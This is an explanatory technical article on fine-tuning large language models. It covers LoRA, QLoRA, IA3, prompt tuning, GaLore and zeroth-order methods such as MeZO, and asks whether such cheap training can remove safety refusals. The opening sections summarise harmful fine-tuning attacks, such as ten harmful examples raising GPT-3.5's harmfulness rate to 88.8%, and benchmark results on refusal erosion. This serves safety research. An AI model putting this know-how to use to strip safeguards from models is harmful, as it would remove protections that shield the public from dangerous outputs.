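# Whether gradient-free or low-memory fine-tuning can remove safety training from deployed models

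## What is safety training, and why does ordinary fine-tuning undo it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. It stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, or parameters. A small model has a few billion of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. Developers first set the weights through pre-training, which trains the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pre-training favours plausible continuations on any subject, so a model that has only been pre-trained may respond to a dangerous question with a plausible answer.

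Safety training is the later stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In the simplest version, developers pair harmful questions with refusals and train the model to produce those refusals. In other versions, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the better kind more likely. *RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and *DPO* (direct preference optimisation) both work this way, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names them as the typical choices before a release. A provider can also run filters around a model on its own servers, but the model's own refusals come from its weights.

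Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A company might do it to get summaries in its house style, or database queries in the dialect it uses. The training program shows the model an input, measures how unlikely the model finds the desired answer (this number is the loss), works out how each weight should change to lower the loss, changes all of them slightly, and repeats. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for a change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

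Σ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where xᵢ is the text that comes before the answer in example i, aᵢ is the desired answer, and p is the probability that the changed model gives to that answer.

The sum covers only the new examples and has no term for refusals, so refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning only if the changes that fit the new data happen not to affect them. Safety training also has no special status among the things the weights encode. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a kind of fine-tuning, which seems right because the refusals came from weight updates and further updates can remove them.

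### Who can fine-tune a deployed model

How much this matters depends on who has access to the weights. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can't control what they do with them. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, that determined attackers could fine-tune away the model's refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. The remaining limits on such an attacker are data, skill and hardware.

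Tuning a model through a provider's service is a different case, because the weights never leave the provider. Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning of several Gemini models this way. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and serves the result. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which the customer chooses the data and the provider controls everything else, including the training algorithm and any screening of the upload. OpenAI is closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

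Some manufacturers install models on the user's device. In 2025 Apple described one with roughly 3 billion parameters, and MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* quotes the company on a 2026 successor with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The weights are stored on the device, but the manufacturer's software controls what anyone can do with them. For a while Apple let app developers train adapters, small add-ons that give the on-device model new skills. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page now lists version 26.0.0 of the toolkit as the last and as incompatible with version 27 of its operating systems, and a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that Apple has dropped adapters.

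These cases overlap in practice. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop can modify the weights freely but is limited by the laptop's memory. A user can also end up with a tuned model without doing the tuning. Li and colleagues list the sharing of tampered adapters on public platforms as a separate kind of attack, since the person who downloads one may never see how its maker trained it.

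### What ten examples did in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could tune only through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. To test the models, they wrote a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their main measure, the harmfulness rate, is the share of answers graded 5.

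Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 US cents, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, after five updates to the weights, and to 80.3% with fifty. Safety training had used far more examples, at least thousands and possibly millions. The harmful examples did not overlap with the test questions, so the models had lost a general habit of refusing, not just memorised the bad answers.

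Qi and colleagues also tuned both models on ordinary, harmless instruction-following data. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used public dataset, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. The starting rates differ because each dataset was used with its own system prompt, which itself shifts behaviour a little. The damage is much smaller than with harmful examples, but a developer tuning a model for an innocent purpose has little reason to check for it.

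GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, and OpenAI plans to shut down its fine-tuned versions on 23 October 2026, but later work has confirmed the result on newer models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them specially hardened. For every model, at least one attack made it far more harmful while preserving most of its general ability. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness in their tests, as it did in some of the tests by Li and colleagues. Early runs on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave no sign that larger models are more resistant.

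### Attack success rate

Most studies in this field report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a judge the study specifies. The judge is usually another language model or a trained classifier, because reading thousands of answers by hand would take too long. The harmfulness rate in the 2023 study is a stricter version of this measure because it excludes answers that the judge found only partly harmful.

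In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tuned three open-weight models on harmful examples, on school mathematics problems and on database code. They tested the models with requests from the benchmark of Qi and colleagues, but used a classifier as the judge instead of GPT-4. The table shows attack success rates before tuning and after the longest run they tried.

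| Model | Before | Harmful data | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 100% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 23.6% | 100% | 42.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 100% | 31.6% | 52.8% |

The rates after fine-tuning need to be compared with those in the "before" column. Mistral's model answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, so a rate of 42% afterwards is a smaller increase than it would be for Llama. Rates from studies with different judges or different test requests are not directly comparable.

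A high score also does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful, with no other condition, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with everything but may give few useful answers. They therefore counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its original accuracy. Many studies set no such limit, so their attack success rates are a better measure of lost refusals than of the harm someone could do with the model.

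### Why the refusals go

Fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes safety training in a fairly simple way. The model forgets its refusals while relearning the harmful answers they had suppressed. Huang and colleagues observed both effects in a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training until they added it themselves. They tuned this model on mixtures of harmless and harmful data and measured how well it still fitted the original safety data. The more harmful data in the mixture, the worse the fit became. In separate runs on harmful data alone, the model also got better at producing harmful answers, including answers to questions it had never seen in training.

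It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training. Qi and colleagues offered two guesses. The model may simply forget its safety training, or helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, so that more practice at following instructions makes the model more inclined to follow all of them. Zhang and colleagues looked for a more mechanical explanation in the gradients, which give the direction each weight should move to lower the loss. They found that the gradients that improve refusals occupy a small set of directions, while those that improve performance on a task spread over many. The two often point in partly opposite directions, so a training step that improves mathematics or code also makes the model slightly less likely to refuse, and these changes add up over a long run. Consistent with this, the attack success rate in their data rose steadily with training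 time for all three models.

Fine-tuning tends to weaken safety training, but it doesn't always. When Huang and colleagues trained only on a harmless task, judging whether film reviews are positive, the harmful score barely moved. They had chosen small update steps partly because small steps had that effect. Qi and colleagues found that larger steps on harmless data generally did more damage. A careful developer can probably keep most of a model's refusals through a harmless fine-tune, but someone trying to remove them has no reason to take that care.

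### What fills the memory

All of these experiments needed hardware that could train a model. Training requires far more hardware than running a model, mostly because it uses more memory.

To run a model, a computer must hold its weights in memory, at 2 bytes each in the usual 16-bit format. Ordinary fine-tuning must also store the gradient, which has one number for every weight and is computed by backpropagation, a backward pass through the network after the normal forward pass. The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, called moments, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of each update. The updates are often so small that 16-bit numbers would round them away, so the training program keeps a second copy of the weights at 32 bits. *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the bytes each of these takes, and for a model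 with 8 billion parameters they add up as follows.

| In memory | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two moments, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

Other papers use slightly different counts. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the 32-bit copy and gives a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB here. *ChunkFT* (2026) assumes 32-bit gradients, which gives 18 bytes per parameter, or 144 GB. None of these totals fits on an 80 GB data-centre graphics card, let alone a laptop.

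The total also leaves out the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the computer has to store because backpropagation needs them. Their size depends on the model's depth and width and on the amount of text processed at once, which is the length of the examples multiplied by their number (the batch size). With small batches, the optimiser's data take up a large part of the memory, but with large ones, as *A Memory Efficient Randomized Subspace Optimization Method for Training Large Language Models* (2025) shows for a model with a billion parameters, activations account for nearly all of it. A common way to save memory is to discard most of the activations and recompute them during the backward pass. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that this cuts activation memory by more than 80% and adds about 30% more computation.

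Running the same model takes much less memory. The 16-bit weights need 16 GB, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, reduces this to about 4 GB at 4 bits each. A person whose computer can comfortably run an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore need 8 to 32 times as much memory for ordinary fine-tuning. One workaround is to keep most of the data in the computer's main memory and send it to the graphics card layer by layer, as Yang and colleagues did to tune a 72-billion-parameter model on four consumer cards. The total memory needed stays the same, which by the same count is about 1.15 terabytes for a model of that size.

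To need fewer bytes in the first place, one has to remove something from the sum, and the sum has three places to cut.

Training fewer parameters reduces memory use. Of the 16 bytes per parameter, 14 are needed only if that parameter is being trained. Freezing the original weights and training a small number of new ones therefore eliminates nearly all of the 112 GB needed beyond the weights themselves. The best-known method of this kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). With 80 million trainable parameters, equal to 1% of the model's size, the new weights and the values stored to update them take about 1.3 GB.

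Freezing the original weights also makes it possible to compress them, because they no longer have to be precise enough to record small updates. Storing them at 4 bits each cuts their size from 16 GB to about 4 GB. Training then updates only the small set of new weights, which are kept at higher precision.

The third way to save memory is to drop backpropagation. The first two leave most of the activations in memory, because the backward pass still has to go through the frozen layers. *ChunkFT* reports measurements for Llama 2-7B, whose 16-bit weights alone take about 13.5 GB. Tuning it with LoRA took 14.2 GB with one example at a time and 64.9 GB with 64, even with recomputation switched on. A method that never runs a backward pass has no gradient to store and can discard each activation as soon as the next layer has used it. Zeroth-order optimisation and evolution strategies avoid the backward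 pass by making small random changes to the weights, running the model forwards, and using the resulting scores to decide which way to adjust the weights. In their leanest forms, they need little more memory than running the model does.

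## How do LoRA and similar methods change a model's weights?

The most widely used low-memory methods keep backpropagation and train a small set of numbers added to the frozen weights. LoRA is by far the most common. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) examined 49,982 configuration files for such add-ons on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and found that 48,007 were for LoRA, 640 for prompt tuning and 100 for IA3. The low memory use of these methods is a poor guide to how much they change the model.

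Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. A weight matrix W turns a list of numbers x, which represents a piece of the text, into another list, Wx. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example length for these lists. A matrix that turns one list of that length into another has 16,777,216 weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can change each of them separately. The tuned matrix is W + ΔW, where ΔW is the total change.

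### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed building ΔW from two thin matrices, B and A. The original W stays frozen, and training changes only the thin ones:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

In the example, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The person running the training chooses r, the rank. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072 trained numbers, 0.78% as many as the 16.8 million in W.

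The rank also limits what the update can do, because a matrix's rank is the number of independent directions its output can take. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B turns those 16 into 4,096 adjustments to the output. If two inputs produce the same 16 numbers, they get the same adjustment, and every adjustment is a mixture of the same 16 patterns. Ordinary fine-tuning can give ΔW any rank up to 4,096.

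The factor α/r scales the update, so doubling α doubles the change to W for the same B and A. Hu and colleagues divide by r so that they don't have to readjust the other training settings when they change the rank.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is therefore zero, and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. If G is the gradient for W and s is short for α/r, the gradients for the thin matrices are

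for B: s · GAᵀ  for A: s · BᵀG

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. Because B is zero at the first step, A has no gradient yet and only B moves. From then on both do. The training program can compute these two gradients directly from the layer's input and the error signal coming back from later layers, so it never has to store the full G.

LoRA reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. When Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two matrices per layer, the file that stores the result of training shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. The frozen weights and the activations take up most of the remaining training memory.

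After training, the user can keep B and A as a separate file or add their product to W and save the sum. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. The merged weights contain no separate LoRA part to remove, but someone who also has B and A can subtract their product to recover the original weights.

Researchers disagree about how much a low rank reduces LoRA's performance. On a task that turns questions into database queries, Hu and colleagues got 73.4% accuracy from GPT-3 with rank 1, and 73.8% with either rank 8 or ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and gave a new language as a likely exception. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which LoRA performs worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the disagreement may come from where in the model people apply LoRA. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers,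 Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) matched ordinary fine-tuning only when they added LoRA to every large matrix in each layer, while the choice of rank made no difference.

### LoRA over 4-bit weights

QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced, also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 levels, so QLoRA divides the weights into blocks of 64, records a scale factor for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest level. The weights of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve, so the levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. The scale factors would add half a bit per weight, but QLoRA compresses them too, reducing this to about an eighth of a bit.

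The program uses this form only to store the model's weights. For each layer's computation in the forward or backward pass, it expands that layer's weights to 16 bits and multiplies at that precision. The error signal passes through the expanded weights to B and A, which stay at 16 bits throughout and are the only numbers that training changes.

With this method, Dettmers and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB graphics card, where ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 GB. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they found that the 4-bit weights took 5,048 MB, the LoRA matrices 26 MB, and the gradients for the layers' inputs 567 MB, or 18 MB per training example if the program recomputed intermediate results. The LoRA matrices take up so little memory that lowering their rank saves almost none.

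QLoRA rounds the original model's 16-bit weights before training, which shifts almost every weight slightly. Training then adds the LoRA update, BA. The total difference from the original model is therefore the rounding error plus BA, and the rounding error is generally not low-rank.

The compression also makes merging harder. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) separates methods that only make training cheaper from those that can merge the update directly into a quantised model. The expanded weights lie exactly on the 16 levels, so adding BA and rounding back to 4 bits with the same scale factors erases any change smaller than half the gap to the next level. Keeping B and A separate avoids this, as does saving the merged model at 16 bits, which takes about four times the space.

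### IA3 and prompt tuning

IA3 trains vectors of multipliers instead of matrices. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which adds three of these vectors to each layer. Two rescale the keys and values, which the model uses to decide which parts of the text to draw on and what to take from them. The third rescales intermediate results in the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. All the multipliers start at 1, so at first they have no effect.

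Multiplying one output of a matrix by 1.1 gives the same result as multiplying the whole corresponding row of weights by 1.1. In symbols, with l for the vector of multipliers and ⊙ for multiplication row by row,

l ⊙ (Wx) = (l ⊙ W)x

A user can therefore merge the multipliers into the weights permanently, as with LoRA. The example matrix needs only 4,096 multipliers, 1/32 as many values as LoRA trains at rank 16. These multipliers can still change all 16.8 million weights, and if W has full rank and every multiplier differs from 1, the change to W also has full rank.

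However, IA3 can change the weights much less freely than that rank suggests. Each row stays proportional to its original values, so each output still responds to the same pattern in the input, only more strongly or more weakly. LoRA can make an output respond to a new pattern. Liu and colleagues needed only 4.2 MB to store the IA3 changes for a model whose own file takes 41.5 GB. Training with IA3 takes about as much memory as training with LoRA.

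Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model turns each input token into a vector before its first layer. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained a few extra vectors and placed them in front of the vectors for the user's text. These extra vectors don't have to match any token in the model's vocabulary, so a user generally can't type them. For a model with 11 billion parameters, five of them contained 20,480 numbers in total.

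Training the vectors still requires backpropagation through the entire frozen network, so the network's weights and activations must stay in memory. Deleting the vectors restores the original model exactly.

Prompt tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot, even though it changes no weights. In the largest model that Lester and colleagues tested, it matched ordinary fine-tuning on a set of eight language tasks, but Liu and colleagues could not get reasonable accuracy from it with a different model and different data. It can also affect refusals. In tests by Taraghi and colleagues, prompt-based methods reduced safety more often than LoRA or IA3 did, even with harmless training data.

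### Compressing the gradients

The optimiser's data can also shrink while every weight stays trainable. GaLore, the method of Zhao and colleagues, does this by compressing the gradient before the optimiser uses it. For each matrix, a training step goes as follows:

1. Backpropagation computes the full gradient G, which has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns in the example.
2. The program multiplies it by a thin matrix P to get a compressed gradient R = PᵀG, with only 16 rows at rank 16.
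3. Adam updates its two moments for R and computes a compressed step N.
4. The program expands the step to full size, PN, and uses it to update W.

Adam now stores 131,072 numbers for this matrix instead of 33.6 million. The program chooses P to cover the directions in which the gradient is strongest and recomputes it every few hundred steps. As *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out, LoRA and GaLore are low-rank in different senses. LoRA restricts the change to the weights, while GaLore restricts the optimiser's stored state.

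*GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the memory that GaLore and LoRA need. Leaving out gradients and activations, a matrix with m rows and n columns requires storing mn + mr + 2nr numbers with GaLore and mn + 3mr + 3nr with LoRA, where r is the rank. In the example, GaLore stores 196,608 numbers beyond the weights themselves and LoRA stores 393,216, so GaLore needs less extra memory even though it trains all the weights. GaLore can also avoid storing all the gradients at once by updating each layer as soon as the backward pass reaches it and then discarding that layer's gradient. LoRA still has the advantage that its frozen weights are easier to compress.

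A single GaLore step has a rank of at most 16 in this example, but the total change can have a much higher rank because each new P lets the weights change in new directions. Reaching the full rank of 4,096 takes at least 256 different versions of P, or more than 50,000 steps if the program changes P every 200 steps. A short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would use five versions and reach a rank of at most 80. This limit matters much less with a higher rank setting. Su and colleagues used a setting of 1,024 to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 500 billion tokens, and it performed about as well as one they trained with 8-bit Adam. Compressed gradients were enough to turn random weights into a working language model, so they should also be enough for the much smaller changes made in fine-tuning.

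### Four meanings of a small update

People often describe low-memory fine-tuning as a small update to the model. They may mean that it trains few numbers, changes few of the weights, or produces a ΔW that has low rank or is small in total size. These properties are largely independent. The table gives three of them, along with the size of Adam's moments, for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The counts for prompt tuning cover the whole model, and QLoRA has the same figures as LoRA, ignoring the rounding of the frozen weights.

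| Method | Numbers trained | Numbers in Adam's moments | Highest possible rank of ΔW | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 33,554,432 | 4,096 | all |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 262,144 | 16 | all |
| IA3 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 4,096 | all |
| Prompt tuning, 5 vectors | 20,480 | 40,960 | 0 | none |
| GaLore, rank 16 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 | 4,096 in a long run | all |

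Training fewer numbers or keeping fewer moments saves memory, but it doesn't determine how many weights change. With LoRA, the change to the weight in row i and column j is

(α/r) · (bᵢ₁a₁ⱼ + bᵢ₂a₂ⱼ + … + bᵢ₁₆a₁₆ⱼ)

which is zero only if the 16 products happen to cancel out or are all zero. After training, practically every entry of BA differs from zero, so 131,072 trained numbers alter 16.8 million weights. Even rank 1, with 8,192 trained numbers, can alter all of them. Some of these changes are so small that they disappear when the user merges the update into 16-bit weights, but the method itself puts no limit on the share of weights that change. Other methods do. Liu and colleagues compared IA3 with FISH Mask, which selects a small subset of the weights, 0.2% or 0.02% in their tests, and trains only those.

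An update that changes few weights doesn't necessarily have low rank either. Changing only the diagonal of the example matrix alters 4,096 weights, or 0.024% of them, but can produce a ΔW of full rank.

A low-rank change can still have a large effect on behaviour. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. When they used ordinary fine-tuning on a 14-billion-parameter model, the changes in most layers had a stable rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry most of a change) of about 40 to 100. LoRA at rank 1 made the model about as safe. This training added refusals rather than removing them, but it shows that changing one direction per matrix can be enough to alter how a model responds to harmful requests. IA3's changes have a high rank, yet Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found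 in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that it barely weakened refusals, while LoRA weakened them in most of the models they tested.

The usual measure of the total size of the change, ΔW, is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The rank and the number of trained parameters don't limit this norm. If every entry of B became ten times as large, ΔW would have ten times the norm, with the same rank, number of trained parameters and memory use.

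Hu and colleagues measured this norm for one matrix in the middle of GPT-3. The original weights had a norm of 61.95. The LoRA update had a norm of 6.91 at rank 4, about 11% of the original, and 3.57 at rank 64. The rank-4 update was nearly twice as large even though it had a sixteenth as many trained parameters. This shows that a lower rank can give a larger update, but one matrix in one model isn't enough to show that it usually does.

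Hu and colleagues also measured how strongly the original matrix acted in the directions of the rank-4 update. Its norm there was only 0.32, and the update's was more than 20 times as large. An update that is small compared with the whole matrix can therefore outweigh the original weights in the few directions where it acts. They concluded that LoRA may amplify features that the model learned in pre-training but hardly used.

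## How does fine-tuning without backpropagation change the weights?

LoRA, QLoRA and GaLore all use backpropagation to compute which way to adjust each trained parameter. Zeroth-order optimisation and evolution strategies instead estimate this by randomly changing the model's weights and scoring the results. This works much better than one would expect, but it changes nearly every weight, and most of the change is unrelated to the task.

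### Estimating a slope from two losses

Zeroth-order optimisation usually starts from the two-point estimate:

g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε) · z

Here L is the loss, θ is the list of all weights, z is a list of random numbers of the same length, and ε is a small number that sets how far the program shifts the weights for each measurement. The program measures the loss with the weights shifted slightly along z, then with them shifted equally far in the opposite direction. The fraction is a single number, the slope of the loss along z. Multiplying it by z gives an estimated gradient g with one entry per weight, and the program subtracts a small multiple of g from the weights.

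Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its loss is L = a² + 4b². At a = 1 and b = 1, the loss is 5 and the true gradient is (2, 8), so both weights should shrink, b faster than a. If the program draws z = (1, −1) and uses ε = 0.01, the loss is 4.9405 at (1.01, 0.99) and 5.0605 at (0.99, 1.01). Dividing the difference, −0.12, by 2ε = 0.02 gives a slope of −6, and multiplying the slope by z gives g = (−6, 6).

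This estimate has the right sign for b and the wrong sign for a. A step of 0.01 times g takes the weights to (1.06, 0.94) and lowers the loss to about 4.66. The step helps even though a moves away from its best value, because b has more influence on the loss. The same step along the true gradient would have lowered the loss to about 4.35.

Over many steps the errors tend to cancel. If the program had drawn z = (1, 1), the slope would have been 10 and the estimate (10, 10). The average of (−6, 6) and (10, 10) is (2, 8), which is exactly the gradient. In a large model the entries of z come from a bell curve and the errors from two draws don't cancel exactly, but for small ε the average over many draws still approaches the gradient.

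### One step of MeZO

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, turned this estimate into a practical way to tune language models. They called it MeZO, for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimiser. One step goes as follows:

1. The program picks a few training examples and a random seed, which is a number that determines everything a random-number generator will produce.
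2. It generates z from the seed, piece by piece, adds εz to the weights, and runs the model forwards to get the first loss.
3. It restarts the generator from the same seed, subtracts 2εz, and gets the second loss on the same examples.
4. It generates z a third time and adds εz, which restores the original weights.
5. It computes the slope from the two losses, generates z a fourth time, and subtracts z times the slope times the step size.

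The program saves memory by storing a seed instead of the random vector z. For a model with 8 billion weights, z has 8 billion entries, which would take 16 GB at 16 bits each, as much as the model itself. A random number generator always produces the same numbers in the same order from the same seed, so the program can discard z and regenerate it when needed. It also changes the weights in place, so it never holds a second copy of the model.

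Using seeds also means the result of training takes very little storage. Anyone with the original weights and the same random number generator can replay a run from the seed and slope for each step. At 4 bytes per seed and 4 per slope, a run of 20,000 steps fits in 160 kilobytes, compared with 35 MB for the LoRA file that Hu and colleagues made for GPT-3.

Even so, MeZO's update is neither sparse nor low-rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 block of random numbers practically always has full rank, so a single step can change all 16.8 million weights in the example matrix with an update of rank 4,096. GaLore at rank 16 would need more than 50,000 steps to reach that rank. MeZO's update can be small in only one of the four senses, total size, and whether it is depends on the step size and the length of the run.

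### Why random steps work in billions of dimensions

The more weights a model has, the closer a random direction usually is to perpendicular to the gradient. In the two-weight example, the cosine of the angle between z and the gradient is about −0.51, where 1 or −1 means they lie on the same line and 0 means they are perpendicular. With d weights, the cosine's typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.00001 for 8 billion weights, so nearly all of a MeZO step runs perpendicular to the gradient. The gradient estimate is also far too long, typically about √d, or 90,000, times the length of the true gradient. Classical theory suggested that zeroth-order methods would be impractically slow on large models because the number of steps should grow with the number of weights.

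Malladi and colleagues explain the better result by the shape of the loss. Suppose the two-weight model gains 8 billion more weights that have no effect on the loss. The list z now has 8 billion more random entries, and the added weights change at random, but the two losses are still 4.9405 and 5.0605. The slope is therefore still −6, and a and b move exactly as before. The loss again falls to about 4.66, even though the cosine has shrunk to −0.000008.

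Real weights aren't perfectly irrelevant, so the argument needs a measure of how much the random movement costs. Curvature provides one. It describes how fast the slope changes along a direction, and therefore how badly a long step in that direction overshoots. For a small step size η, the average change in the loss is approximately

for a gradient step: −η‖∇L‖² + ½η²‖∇L‖² · κ

for a zeroth-order step: −η‖∇L‖² + ½η²‖∇L‖² · (tr H + 2κ)

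where ∇L is the gradient, ‖∇L‖ is its length, κ is the curvature along it, and tr H is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. The terms with η alone are the same, so both kinds of step make the same progress on average. They differ in the penalty for overshooting. A gradient step pays only for the curvature along the gradient, while a random step pays for the curvature in every direction at once. If tr H is large, the program has to use a much smaller η to keep the penalty down, and then needs more steps.

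The effective rank of the curvature, r, is the total curvature, tr H, divided by the largest curvature in any direction. Zeroth-order training takes steps roughly r times smaller than gradient training does, so it needs roughly r times as many. In the example, the curvatures are 2 and 8, so r = 10/8 = 1.25. Adding the 8 billion flat weights doesn't change r, because their curvature is zero. If the curvature were the same in every direction, r would be about 8 billion and the method would be too slow to use.

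Malladi and colleagues credit pre-training and well-chosen prompts for the small number of directions that matter in fine-tuning. A pre-trained model can already nearly do a task presented in a familiar form, so changing its weights still makes much difference in only a few directions. Later evidence also suggests that few directions matter. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites work from the same year in which Liang and colleagues found that the fine-tuning loss curves along few directions. Its own experiments with evolution strategies show the weights drifting almost as if the loss landscape were completely flat. *RoZO* (Song and Li, 2026) reports a related finding about the gradient rather than the curvature, which is that the gradients of attention matrices have a strongly low-rank structure during fine-tuning.

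The number of weights still matters in theory. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the step size that shrinks as the number of weights grows, and as the square of the perturbation size grows. In theory, a very small perturbation keeps this limit from mattering, but on a real computer the two losses eventually become so similar that rounding hides the difference between them. Liu, Wu and colleagues rejected zeroth-order optimisation as a full replacement for gradient-based safety training, judging it slower and less stable.

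### Steps, time and memory

For models that people actually tune, the slowdown is large but tolerable. *FZOO* (2025), which proposes a faster method of the same kind, reports that MeZO usually needs tens of times more steps than gradient training. Each MeZO step takes about two-thirds as much computation as a gradient step, because it uses two forward passes, while a gradient step uses one forward pass and a backward pass that takes roughly twice as much computation. A run with 30 times as many steps would then need about 20 times as much computation.

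Running time can look better than that for very large models, because ordinary fine-tuning has to split them across several graphics cards that exchange data. Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO cut GPU-hours (the number of cards multiplied by the hours they run) by up to half and memory use by up to a factor of twelve. On a single 80 GB card, they could tune a 30-billion-parameter model with MeZO but only a 2.7-billion-parameter model with backpropagation. *FZOO* puts the memory for tuning a 30-billion-parameter model with Adam at 633 GB. The model's 16-bit weights take about 60 GB.

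The saving also depends on the length of the training texts. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the size of the activations that backpropagation must store. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B and 16-bit numbers, the result is 9.5 GB for one example of 1,024 tokens and 102.5 GB for one of 4,096 tokens. The total grows this fast because it includes the attention scores, which link every token to every other. Recomputing most of the activations would reduce the two figures to about 1.7 and 18 GB, and much current software avoids storing the attention scores. MeZO doesn't need to store activations for backpropagation, though it still needs some working memory on top of the weights.

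Newer variants are designed to recover some of the lost speed. *FZOO* adjusts the step size to how widely the losses of several perturbed models in a batch vary. On average, it was 3 percentage points more accurate than MeZO with a third of the forward passes. On RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, it needed one-eighteenth as many passes as MeZO and came close to Adam's speed.

Adding Adam's two moments to MeZO also improves accuracy, but it loses much of MeZO's memory saving. In a test by Song and Li on judging whether one sentence follows from another, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.6% and peak memory from 3.00 to 7.42 GB. Their own method, RoZO, reached 61.7% with 2.82 GB. RoZO trains only LoRA matrices and chooses random changes that fit the matrices' low-rank form.

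Song and Li also tuned a 13-billion-parameter model, OPT-13B, on 1,000 examples for each of 11 tasks. The table gives the scores for some of these tasks and the average over all 11, in per cent.

| Task | No tuning | MeZO | RoZO | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 58.8 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 59.1 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| Word meaning in context (WiC) | 55.2 | 59.4 | 61.3 | 70.1 |
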